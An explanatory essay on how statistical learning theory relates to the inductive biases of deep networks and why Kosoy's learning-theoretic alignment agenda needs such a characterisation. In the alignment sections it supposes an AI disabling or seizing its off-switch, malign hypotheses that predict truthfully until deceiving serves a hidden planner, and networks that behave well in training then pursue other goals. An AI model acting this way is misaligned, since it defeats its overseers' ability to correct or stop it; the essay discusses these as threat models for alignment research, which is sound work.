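# Relating deep learning inductive biases to hypothesis classes with provable guarantees

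## What is a hypothesis class, and why is "everything the network can represent" the wrong one?

Statistical learning theory studies when a rule learned from examples will also work on new examples. Theorists assume a set of rules from which the learner chooses, or a weighting over those rules, and derive how many examples are enough. Deep learning, the method behind current image recognisers and language models, trains neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. Training tunes the weights until the outputs match the data. Trained networks do well on new data, but for the networks in use, nobody has written down a set or weighting that both matches what training does and yields useful theorems. The obvious candidate, the set of all functions that the network can compute, fails for reasons that also constrain every other candidate.

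### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, the learner receives inputs with their correct labels and returns a function that labels new inputs. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses the example of a visitor to an island who tastes some papayas and wants to predict from colour and softness which of the others are tasty. The training error of a prediction rule is the fraction of the tasted papayas it mislabels. Its true error is the probability that it mislabels a new papaya from the same source. Nobody can compute the true error directly, so practitioners estimate it by the test error, which is the error on examples kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error. The standard theory assumes that all examples, old and new, are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

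A rule can have low training error and still predict badly. For example, a rule could repeat the recorded label for every papaya already tasted and answer "not tasty" for all others. It makes no mistakes on the training data, but if half of the island's papayas are tasty, it is wrong on half of the new ones. To exclude such rules, the visitor can decide beforehand to consider only rules of a certain form, such as those that call a papaya tasty when its colour and softness fall inside some rectangle. These rules form a hypothesis class, which is the set of functions a learner is assumed to choose from, fixed before it sees data. A prior is a weighting over hypotheses, also fixed before the data, that marks some as preferred. Inductive bias is the general term for whatever makes a learner prefer one of two functions that fit the data equally well.

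### What a finite class costs

The simplest guarantee concerns a class H with finitely many functions, in the realizable case, where at least one function in H has no error at all. The learner returns any function in H that fits all n training examples. Call a function bad if its true error exceeds ε. A given bad function labels one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, and all n of them with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad functions, so the probability that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |H|·e^(−εn). This probability is no more than δ as soon as

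n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, the learner's function has true error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. That number is an upper bound on the sample complexity of H, the number of examples needed to reach error ε with confidence 1 − δ.

Suppose we want at most 1% error with 99% confidence (ε = δ = 0.01). If 1,000 bits can identify any function in the class, the class has at most 2^1000 members, ln|H| is about 693, and about 70,000 examples suffice. If we instead use a network with a million 16-bit weights and treat every setting of the weights as an equally admissible hypothesis, the class has up to 2^16,000,000 members, and the same formula gives about 1.1 billion examples. If no function in the class is perfect, the textbook's bound uses ε² instead of ε and rises to about 220 billion.

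The formula can also be solved for the error rate that a fixed amount of data guarantees. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, has 50,000 training images. With that much data, the guaranteed error rate for the million-weight class is at most 222. This bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules nothing out, because an error rate of 1 already means that every answer is wrong.

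### Letting each hypothesis pay for itself

A small change to the proof removes the charge for the size of the class. Instead of one tolerance ε for all functions, give each function h its own tolerance, chosen so that a function worse than its tolerance has probability at most δ·P(h) of fitting the sample. Here P is a prior whose weights add up to at most 1. The total probability of failure is then still at most δ, and every function that fits all n examples satisfies

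true error of h ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

A description language supplies such a prior. Suppose each function has a description in bits and no description is the beginning of another. Then the weights 2^(−length) add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality), so we can use them as P(h), and ln(1/P(h)) is the description length times ln 2. The guarantee for a hypothesis then depends on its own description length, not on the size of the class. A network from the million-weight class with a 1,000-bit description needs about 70,000 examples for the guarantee, the same as in the small class, even though the other 2^16,000,000 settings remain available. If the network doesn't fit the training data perfectly, the bound becomes the training error plus √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n). Bounds of this type are called Occam bounds, after the maxim to prefer the simpler of two explanations.

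Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that the same hypothesis can have a description of length 3 in one language and 100,000 in another, so shortness alone cannot make a function generalise. The guarantee requires choosing the language before seeing the data. Someone who chooses it afterwards can describe the trained network with a single bit, but the theorem no longer applies.

### Uniform convergence and the VC dimension

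Classes with real-valued parameters are infinite, so counting their members is useless. The classical theory replaces counting with two ideas. A class has the uniform convergence property if, given enough examples, training error and true error are within ε of each other for all functions in the class at once, with high probability and for any data distribution. "At once" matters because the learner picks its function after seeing the data, while the law of large numbers only covers a function fixed in advance.

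The second idea measures the richness of a class by what it can fit. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labeling those inputs 0 or 1, some function in the class produces that labeling. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Thresholds on a line ("1 below this point, 0 above it") shatter one point but never two, so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals have VC dimension 2, and axis-aligned rectangles in the plane have VC dimension 4. The VC dimension often equals the number of parameters, but not always. For example, the classifiers obtained by thresholding sin(θx) have a single parameter, θ, and infinite VC dimension.

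For two-label classification, a theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis shows that a class is learnable over all distributions exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. Uniform convergence holds under the same condition, and the number of examples required grows in proportion to d/ε² in the general case. In practice, this suggests keeping the class small relative to the data, or accepting a worse fit to get a simpler class. For neural networks, the VC dimension grows with the number of weights, which in practice far exceeds the number of examples.

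The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every distribution, so a class too rich for such a guarantee may still work well on the particular data a learner meets. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) stress in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that good generalisation without a small class is therefore consistent with the theory, although the theory does not explain it.

### Networks that fit random labels

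In the mid-2010s, researchers commonly responded to large parameter counts by arguing that a network's effective class must be much smaller than its nominal one, because training, or added penalties on large weights, would confine it to simple functions. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took standard image-recognition networks, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained again with the same settings. Since the random labels had no relation to the images, they had expected training to stall or at least slow down a great deal.

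On CIFAR-10, the networks reached perfect or almost perfect training accuracy, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. The figures below are for networks trained without data augmentation or weight penalties.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
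| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

On ImageNet, with about a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels without any retuning. Networks also fitted images made of pure noise. When the experimenters corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels until it reached 90%, the error rate of random guessing with ten classes.

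In the Inception row, the generalisation gap is about 14 percentage points with true labels and about 90 with random labels, although the architecture, number of weights and training procedure are the same. A bound that depends only on the class and holds for every distribution must cover both cases, so it can never fall below about 90 points, which makes it useless for the true labels. The VC dimension therefore cannot explain the smaller gap. Neither can Rademacher complexity, a related measure defined as the average success of a class at fitting random labels, which the experiment estimates almost directly.

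Penalties and augmentation did not fix the classical account of generalization. Inception reached 85.75% test accuracy without random cropping of the training images and 89.31% with it, so most of its accuracy did not depend on cropping.

Zhang and colleagues also gave a construction showing that the result is not specific to the architectures they chose. A two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of dimension d. The construction uses d weights to project the inputs onto a line on which no two coincide, then places one hinge-shaped unit just before each projected point. The first unit sets the output at the first point, the second corrects the output at the second point without changing the first, and so on. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each made of 3,072 numbers, about 103,000 weights are enough. Every network in the table has more than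 ten times as many.

### Shrinking the class to what training outputs

These experiments rule out the full class, but one can still study only the functions that training reaches on the real data. Researchers therefore turned to the optimiser. The lecture notes *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) focus on the bias of the optimisation procedure because networks can seemingly express arbitrary functions. Many researchers chose a quantity that training seems to keep small, such as the distance the weights travel from their starting point, and derived bounds by applying uniform convergence to the class of networks for which that quantity is small.

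Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with training sets of increasing size n. Test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), but several of these bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68 because the norms in them grew with n. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the effect depends on the training settings.

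Nagarajan and Kolter's main result concerns the smallest hypothesis class over which uniform convergence can still bound the generalisation gap of a given training algorithm on a given data distribution. This class contains only the functions that the algorithm outputs on typical datasets from that distribution. They constructed a problem on which the algorithm's true generalisation gap is at most ε, but the bound over this class is at least 1 − ε.

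In the construction, each input has a short signal part and a long noise part. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part consists of D independent Gaussian coordinates, with D much larger than n, scaled so that its squared length is about 32. The learner is a linear classifier that starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 on the training data. After this step, its signal weights are 2nu, and its noise weights are the sum of all training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

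On a fresh input, the signal weights contribute 4 towards the correct label. The fresh noise is almost perpendicular to the stored noise, and its contribution shrinks towards zero as D grows relative to n, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training input, the stored noise includes that input's own noise, which adds about 32 more in the correct direction. If we reverse the sign of every noise vector in the training set and leave the signals and labels unchanged, each input's own noise contributes about −32, the total is about −28, and the classifier gets every example in the altered set wrong.

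The reversed dataset is exactly as probable as the original because Gaussian noise is symmetric. Uniform convergence can exclude a fraction δ of all datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every function. With δ at most 1/4, at least half of all datasets remain along with their reversed versions. Some function in the pruned class therefore has a true error below ε but an error of 100% on a dataset that the bound must cover. Every function in the class has low true error, but together the functions depend on so many different datasets that the class looks too rich for uniform convergence to give a useful bound.

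Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in an ordinary network. They trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units to separate points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. The spheres had radii 1 and 1.1, and the training sets ranged from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. Test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified the entire new set. They conjecture that large networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a coarse scale but has many small irregularities near the training points.

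The theorem concerns two-sided bounds, which control deviations in both directions. It does not rule out a purely one-sided argument, although the known techniques, including PAC-Bayes bounds, reduce to the two-sided case in these examples. Uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit penalties on the weights. The theorem is also consistent with the classical one. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains, uniform convergence can be necessary for learning a class under all distributions and still fail to explain one algorithm's generalization on one distribution. But the theorem does show that we can't rely on pruning alone to turn "everything the network can represent" into a class with a useful guarantee.

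### A large class with a soft preference

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that the puzzle comes from looking at the wrong part of the theory, and that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." He separates two kinds of inductive bias. A hard bias removes functions from the class. For example, deleting some weights from a general network and forcing others to be equal can produce a convolutional network, which treats a pattern alike wherever it appears in the image. A soft bias keeps every function in the class but ranks the ones that fit the data. Bounds based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity depend on the whole class, so they favor restricting it. Occam bounds depend only on the function the learner ends up with, so an enormous class does no harm if the preferred functions are the right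 ones.

Wilson's running example is a high-degree polynomial fitted to data with a penalty Σ γʲwⱼ² added to the loss, where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. Because γ > 1, the penalty weighs much more heavily on high powers. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit is a straight line, because that is the polynomial through the points with the smallest penalty. If the data are pure noise, a 150th-degree polynomial with this kind of penalty passes through all the points. The same model thus generalises on structured data and memorises random data, which is the behaviour that seemed strange in networks. In comparisons over three target functions and a range of sample sizes, Wilson found that a penalised 15th-degree polynomial did as well as or better than both a plain quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial.

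The Occam bound also passes the random-label test. Fewer than 2^L functions have descriptions shorter than L bits, while n images in ten categories admit 10ⁿ labellings. So for nearly all random labellings, any function that fits the labels needs close to n·log₂10 bits, whatever description language was fixed beforehand. With a description that long, the bound for imperfect fit guarantees only that the error is at most about √(ln 10 / 2), or 1.07. Since error cannot exceed 1, the bound is vacuous on random labels, but it can be much smaller on true labels if the network found a function with a short description.

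The failure that Nagarajan and Kolter proved also affects bounds that assign each function its own value. An Occam bound must therefore be nearly vacuous in their linear example too, because the trained weights contain the noise of n separate examples and have no short description. Setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with a good bound, but training did not produce that classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that the strong bounds others have proved for compressed or otherwise modified networks also work by suppressing the irregular part of the network. Wilson's bounds for real networks use the compressed size of the stored model. They are sound, but they hold for functions that compress well, and showing that ordinary training produces such functions still takes a separate argument.

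Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a related objection. They argue that the classical theorems connect generalisation to the simplicity of a class, which has a definite meaning. Proposals like Wilson's instead appeal to the simplicity of individual functions, which varies with the language used to describe them, and so rely on the word "simplicity" in place of a theorem. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that compression bounds can be informative, but note that these are tight only when the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the learning problem.

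The two positions are closer than they sound. Wilson is right that existing theory allows a learner that can fit anything to generalise, and his polynomial demonstrates this. But the Occam bound holds for every prior fixed in advance, so it cannot identify the one that matters. The question is therefore what the learner's preference is, rather than how large its class is. Wilson specified the polynomial's preference himself by writing a penalty, but the code that trains a large network has no corresponding line. Whatever preference the network has arises from the architecture, the random starting weights, the optimiser and perhaps other things, and no one chose it as a weighting over functions. Calling it "a preference for simple functions" does not specify it unless the measure of simplicity is also given.

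### Some preference is unavoidable

The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner so general that its preferences do not matter. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version for two-label problems. For any learning algorithm and any number n of training examples smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a task that some function solves without error, but on which the algorithm has a true error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

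The proof uses 2n inputs and all possible ways of labelling them. A sample of n examples leaves at least n inputs unseen. For each unseen input, half of the labellings that agree with the sample assign it one label and half the other, so the algorithm's prediction is wrong for half of them. Its error averaged over all labellings is therefore at least 1/4, so there is some labelling on which its error is at least 1/4. A learner with a different inductive bias, whose class contains little besides the correct function, would learn that labelling easily.

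David Wolpert proved an older version of the no-free-lunch theorem, in which every learner has an average accuracy of 50% on unseen examples when all two-label problems are weighted equally. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) dispute the common conclusion that every problem therefore needs its own specialised learner. Nearly all labellings in Wolpert's average are patternless and cannot be compressed. But using trained networks as compressors, Goldblum and colleagues encoded the real labels of CIFAR-10 and of most of the tabular datasets they tried in far fewer bits than patternless labels would require. A single preference among labellings could therefore suit a wide range of real tasks. The theorems still imply that a learner needs some preference, and a trained network succeeds only when its preference matches the data.

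### What a characterisation has to contain

A characterisation of a deep learning system, in the sense needed to carry theorems over to it, has three parts:

1. A hypothesis class or prior stated without reference to training. "Polynomials, weighted by this penalty on their coefficients" qualifies. "Whatever gradient descent returns" does not, since nobody can work out what it contains except by running gradient descent.
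2. A theorem about learning with that class or prior. It may bound the sample complexity, the generalisation gap or, for a learner that acts in an environment, the regret, which is how much worse it does over time than the best policy. The bound must not be vacuous at realistic amounts of data.
3. An argument that trained networks behave like a learner for that class or prior. This can be a proof about gradient descent on a given architecture, or experiments strong enough to stand in for one.

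The set of all functions a network can represent meets the first requirement and, trivially, the third, since every trained network belongs to it. It fails the second because it is the class that needed 1.1 billion examples. The set of functions that training outputs meets the third by definition but fails the first, and in Nagarajan and Kolter's examples, uniform convergence over it gives no useful theorem. A prior over short descriptions meets the first two, by the Occam bound, but whether it meets the third is an open question. Broadening the class makes it easier to show that trained networks belong to it, but harder to prove anything useful about learning it.

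## Why do learning-theoretic approaches to alignment need this description?

An engineer can measure an image recogniser's error on fresh images without any description of the class it learns. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, cannot rely on measurement as much. Some of the failures it aims to prevent would appear only in situations that no test has covered, and a bad enough one would leave no chance to repair the system and try again. Some researchers therefore look for proofs about how a learning system will behave. Vanessa Kosoy, who leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), set out such a programme in 2018 and calls it the learning-theoretic agenda.

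### From a regret bound to a claim about behaviour

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, meaning systems that build models of the world and use them to plan towards goals. With such a theory, researchers could set up a model and prove within it that an AI design is aligned, or at least state a precise and well-supported conjecture, as cryptographers do. The real system could still be unsafe, but only if the model's assumptions fail. Kosoy compares this to computer security, where a provably secure protocol does not protect a user who chooses a birthday as the password. She doubts that experiments can replace the theory, because without a theory it is hard to tell whether results will carry over to new domains, scales and architectures.

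The guarantees she has in mind are mostly regret bounds. Here the hypotheses describe environments in which a learner acts, instead of rules for labelling inputs. Suppose the learner acts for T rounds and receives a reward between 0 and 1 in each. Its regret is

R_T = T·V* − (expected total reward over the T rounds),

where V* is the average reward per round of the best policy for the true environment. A regret bound for a class H is an upper limit on R_T that holds in every environment in H. A learner whose regret is √T loses 100 units of reward over 10,000 rounds and 1,000 over a million, so its average loss per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

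With a suitable reward, such a bound limits how often a learner takes a harmful action. Suppose that rounds are independent and that disabling an off-switch always earns at least 0.5 less than the best available action. A learner with a total regret of 100 then disables the switch at most 200 times in expectation. The argument doesn't depend on why a learner might want to disable it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021), in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, uses the off-switch to illustrate this indirect style of proof, which he distrusts. Ordinary regret bounds like this one still allow some errors, so they give little reassurance if a single error is irreversible.

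To carry a regret bound over to a deployed system, one has to argue as follows:

1. A theorem shows that every learner of a specified kind has low regret on the class H.
2. The real system is a learner of that kind.
3. The real environment lies in H, or close enough to it.
4. The real system therefore has low regret and, if the reward captures what we want, behaves well.

Nobody can write down the hypothesis class H for a deep network. A theorist can prove the theorem for a convenient class, but then has no grounds for claiming that the network is a learner for that class. Defining H as the set of environments in which the network happens to do well doesn't help, because the regret bound then only repeats the definition. Without a way to show that the network is the kind of learner the theorem describes, the theorem can't be applied to it, however much is known about the environment.

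### When the world is outside the class

The claim about the environment would be difficult even if the class were known. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each hypothesis in H and updates it after every observation. In the realizable case, where H contains the true environment, the learner comes to rely almost completely on the true hypothesis as evidence accumulates. But a learner with limited computing power can usually only work with hypotheses that it can simulate, and the real world contains things as complex as the learner, including the learner itself. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while Bob simulates Alice, neither simulation ever finishes. Game theorists call a version of this difficulty the grain of truth problem. The strategy that learns well against every opponent in a class often lies outside that class, so two such learners cannot both be in the realizable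 case.

One response is an agnostic guarantee, which compares the learner with the best member of H even if none is true. For an environment at distance d from H, such a bound could have the form

R_T ≤ (a term that grows more slowly than T) + c·d·T,

with c a constant. This gives "close enough to H" a definite meaning, but at a price. With c = 1 and d = 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 0.01 per round for ever. Agnostic guarantees are also hard to obtain for learners that act. According to Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, agnostic reinforcement learning usually requires infeasible amounts of data.

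Kosoy's response, infra-Bayesianism, uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, and an adversary may pick any member of the set. For example, a hypothesis about a sequence of bits can fix every odd-numbered bit at 0 and leave the even-numbered ones entirely open. The learner's reward is compared with the best worst-case reward achievable under the true hypothesis. Partial hypotheses make it easier for H to contain the truth, but a vaguer hypothesis guarantees less reward, and one that allows every distribution is always true but may guarantee almost none.

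*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) derives regret bounds for a broad framework of this type. Kosoy and Pathak then asked when a computer can achieve such bounds in reasonable time. In their setting, actions and outcomes are points in Euclidean balls, and unknown linear equations connect each action to the possible average outcomes. Their learner estimates these equations and chooses the action with the best worst-case reward. The worst case includes outcomes outside the estimate, but at a penalty. The learner repeats this action until the average outcome deviates too far from the estimate, then updates the estimate.

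Each update at least doubles a determinant that measures what the learner knows, so about log T updates suffice. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret over n rounds between updates is at most λ + n/λ, where the learner sets λ in advance. The total regret is therefore about λ·log T + T/λ. Setting λ = √T makes this about √T, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak had reached a rate of T^(2/3), and the language model GPT 6 Astra improved it to √T using their notes.

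The result does not extend far. If the outcomes range over a simplex (the higher-dimensional analogue of a triangle) instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no algorithm solves it in polynomial time unless P = NP. In other examples, finding the best action is easy once the true hypothesis is known, but learning that hypothesis is still computationally hard. The robust approach also does not narrow the gap between theorem and network. H no longer has to describe the environment completely, but the learner in the theorem still knows H from the start.

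### The frugal universal prior

The classes with efficient learners are much too simple to describe the real world. Kosoy therefore wants a prior, or a family of priors, that combines four properties:

1. It gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions.
2. It is rich enough to contain sophisticated models of the real world.
3. For each hypothesis, an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy in feasible time, for example in time polynomial in the length of the history and of the hypothesis's description.
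4. If no action is irreversible, a feasible algorithm can learn with a good regret bound.

She calls this a frugal universal prior because it covers a wide range of models and requires little computation. Her starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which maximises expected reward under Solomonoff's prior over all programs. That prior is extremely rich and favours short descriptions. But some programs run for an astronomically long time and others never stop. No algorithm can always tell whether a program will stop, so no algorithm can compute AIXI's choices.

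Restricting the running time of the programs or penalising slow ones, as Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior does, makes the agent computable, but it typically remains far too slow. For example, there are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, so a learner that tests them one by one will never finish, even if each test is quick. Kosoy suspects that such limits work badly because they are unrelated to how a program is built from smaller parts.

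Small Markov decision processes (MDPs) have the opposite strengths. In an MDP, the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. If an MDP has few states and no irreversible moves, known algorithms can learn it and plan in it in polynomial time. But the priors for which this works usually have no preference for simple hypotheses, and a few states cannot describe much. A hundred objects with ten possible conditions each have 10^100 joint states. If moves can be irreversible, approximating the best policy for the prior becomes NP-hard even with only a few candidate environments.

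The fourth property is also harder to state than it seems. Kosoy gives the example of an agent that must type an n-bit password at a terminal and is rewarded only if the whole string is correct. With n = 40, the environment has a short description, about 40 bits plus a fixed amount for the rules, and the agent can get from any state to any other in a few dozen steps. Yet it needs about half a trillion attempts on average to find the password, so a regret bound that grows only polynomially with the description length and the travel time between states cannot hold here. In supervised learning, the only property of the function that affects the Occam bound is its description length, so about 3,200 examples are enough to learn a function with a 40-bit description to 1% error with 99% confidence. A simplicity prior for deep networks might therefore explain how they generalise from labelled data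 without explaining how well they learn by acting.

Kosoy has proposed several languages for writing the hypotheses. One of them, compositional polytope-MDPs, builds environments by putting independent parts side by side and arranging processes in a hierarchy of time scales. An algorithm can compute the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the description, which meets the third requirement. In 2023, Kosoy still had regret bounds for this language on her list of things to prove.

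### Deep learning as a candidate

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy calls it plausible that deep learning algorithms such as transformers, the architecture of most current language models, are already learners for a frugal universal prior. If so, a rigorous theory of their inductive biases would be another way to discover the prior. She doesn't make this work a priority, because academic researchers already give the subject much attention and a substantial breakthrough could make AI systems considerably more capable. She still considers it reasonable work for alignment researchers who are well placed to do it and willing to withhold results if necessary.

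Her evidence is that deep learning succeeds on many different kinds of task. In an interview with Will Petillo, she pointed out that gradient descent fails on some problems even though the network could represent the correct answer exactly, and that for some of these every efficient algorithm fails. Real text, sound and images must therefore have some property that makes them learnable, and because such different material shares it, she expects it to have a simple mathematical description. This conjecture is reasonable, but success on many tasks does not establish that one hypothesis class covers them all. Engineers have tried many architectures and training methods and kept those that worked, so different networks may exploit different regularities.

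Kosoy made a stronger claim in the discussion under Byrnes's post. She wrote that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that approaches zero, relative to some natural prior, as distant rewards come to count almost as much as present ones. Bayesian regret is regret averaged over environments drawn from the prior. She added that deep reinforcement learning algorithms satisfy such bounds too, but "we just don't know how to describe the right prior" or how fast the regret falls. She was more cautious in a reply in the post itself, where she wrote that simple Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for actions, certainly satisfies such a bound, but that little can be proved about the version that uses a deep network.

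This claim depends mostly on the word "natural". For any fixed policy, one can construct an environment that rewards exactly what the policy does, and the policy has no regret relative to a prior that puts all its weight on that environment. The existence of some prior therefore means little. The claim becomes informative only when someone states the prior without reference to the algorithm, which is the first requirement for a characterisation. In the comment, Kosoy expresses confidence that this is possible and mentions a result on three-layer networks as a lead.

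By 2025 she had conjectured that the missing piece was an account of compositionality, the fact that the world consists of parts that one can understand separately. If the hundred objects above do not influence each other, a learner can study a hundred systems of ten states each instead of one system with 10^100 states. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding proposal for CORAL, Kosoy writes that a theory of compositional learning might explain the inductive biases of deep learning, or else lead to competing algorithms with strong guarantees.

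She chose sequence prediction as a relatively easy place to start, which led to *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025). In this setting, a hypothesis assigns to each situation a set of labels that may follow. For example, a Python program that begins with "2=" must continue with another equals sign, but after "2==" many symbols are possible. The learner also predicts a set, and its prediction counts as correct if it includes the label that appears and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. Kosoy proved that, up to logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes over N rounds is bounded by a constant, grows like √N, or grows like N, depending on the hypothesis class. The theorem covers only the realizable case and takes the class as given, so it is a step towards a theory of compositional learning but does not yet identify a class that networks learn.

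Kosoy's programme could succeed without a description of deep learning. She told Petillo that her theory might yield new algorithms with guarantees, or provide idealised models to which engineers could compare real systems, much as they designed deep Q-learning by analogy with simple Q-learning. But new algorithms would have to compete with deep networks, and a theorem about an idealised model would not carry over to a system that is only analogous to it. Proofs about the networks people use would still require a description of deep learning.

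### Could such a prior be safe to build?

Byrnes doubts that a learner can acquire a good enough prior by revising the probabilities of a list of hypotheses. He argues that to predict the consequences of a researcher's next idea better than the researcher can, an AI must be able to come up with that idea itself. He compares inventing concepts to winning a video game, because in both, each move opens up further moves, early hints are unreliable, and the only dependable method is to try things and learn which strategies work. He therefore expects capable systems to apply reinforcement learning to their own thoughts, with subgoals, plans and some monitoring of their own reasoning.

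Such a system might find it useful to take control of its off-switch so that it can keep thinking. This would be a case of inner misalignment, in which an algorithm plans towards a goal other than its training objective. Byrnes concludes that the usual type of regret proof will not work for these systems. They may have no provable regret bound, and any proof of one will have to address inner misalignment explicitly.

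Kosoy agreed that learning requires something like reinforcement learning on thoughts, and said that she was trying to formalise it in a model where the agent can run programs and learn from their outputs. She disputed that her approach leaves no room for inner misalignment. In her framework, inner misalignment appears as malign hypotheses in the prior, such as one that contains a planner and predicts accurately until a false prediction serves the planner's goal. She also rejected Byrnes's description of her work as about a particular class of algorithms, because a regret bound is a condition that an algorithm must meet, whatever happens inside it. She noted that cryptographers can prove a protocol secure against every possible attack under stated assumptions without listing the attacks.

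The comparison with cryptography answers the complaint that a proof must discuss each failure by name, but it helps less with a trained network. Cryptographers write their protocols and know exactly which object the proof concerns, whereas gradient descent produces a network whose algorithm nobody specified. To show that such a network is a learner for H, one would have to rule out a planner inside it that performs well in training and pursues something else afterwards. Byrnes's objection is therefore strongest against the step that connects the theorem to the real system. Kosoy's reply about malign hypotheses also depends on knowing the prior, because we can't work out how much weight it gives them unless we can state it.

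### Demand from outside the agenda

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes many of the same problems in its Alignment Project, which funds research. AISI's *Learning Theory* agenda starts from the view that a model's inductive biases determine how it behaves on new kinds of input. Its questions include which choices of optimiser and architecture favour helpful over deceptive behaviour, and whether researchers can predict sudden changes in honesty by measuring model complexity during training. These questions arise from ordinary work on neural networks and do not assume Kosoy's framework.

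Other items come directly from her work, so they are weaker evidence of an independent need. AISI cites her when it asks for guarantees about agents that can run on leading AI developers' hardware, rather than about idealised Solomonoff predictors. It wants a computable prior that favours simple hypotheses and allows planning and computing Bayesian regret in time polynomial in the description length. It also asks whether the quantity that governs mistakes in ambiguous online learning could predict how well deep networks resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, and how to formalise simplicity bias beyond Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff induction and relate it to the inductive biases of neural networks. AISI says it knows of no prior work on either the computable prior or the link to neural networks.

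## For which networks is the class already known?

For a few kinds of network, all of them extremely wide, purely linear or only two or three layers deep, theorists have described which functions training tends to produce and proved how many examples it needs. These results show that a full characterisation is possible, but each depends on an assumption that practical networks violate.

### Very wide networks

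Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on input x, and θ₀ for its random starting weights. If training moves the weights only slightly, then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, although it can be a complicated function of x. One step of gradient descent on the squared error ½Σᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² changes the weights by −η Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ; θ₀), where η is the step size. The output at any input x therefore changes by

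−η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀).

K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a correction at one input also changes the output at another. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that, in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, K does not depend on the random draw of θ₀ and stays constant during training. The limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the type of unit and the variance of the starting weights.

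A wide two-layer network can fit its data while its weights, and therefore the response of each hidden unit, hardly change. If the summed output of its m hidden units is divided by √m, each unit receives a gradient of order 1/√m, so its weights move about that far. This movement changes the network's output by only about 1/m, but the m units together change it by an amount that does not shrink with width. The linear approximation is exact only at infinite width, but Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, found that it also predicted the outputs of networks of practical size very well.

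In the linear model, each step of gradient descent multiplies the vector of training errors by I − ηH, where H is the n × n matrix with entries K(xᵢ, xⱼ). Errors therefore shrink fastest along the eigenvectors of H with the largest eigenvalues. Each step is a linear combination of the gradients at the training inputs, so gradient descent converges to the weights closest to θ₀ that fit the data. If the initial output is zero, the squared distance from θ₀ to these weights is yᵀH⁻¹y, where y is the vector of labels. Training is therefore equivalent to kernel regression. Among all functions of the form ∇f(x; θ₀)·v that fit the data, it returns the one with the shortest v. A function's kernel norm is the length of the shortest v that produces it, and the hypothesis class is the set of functions whose kernel norm is at most a given bound.

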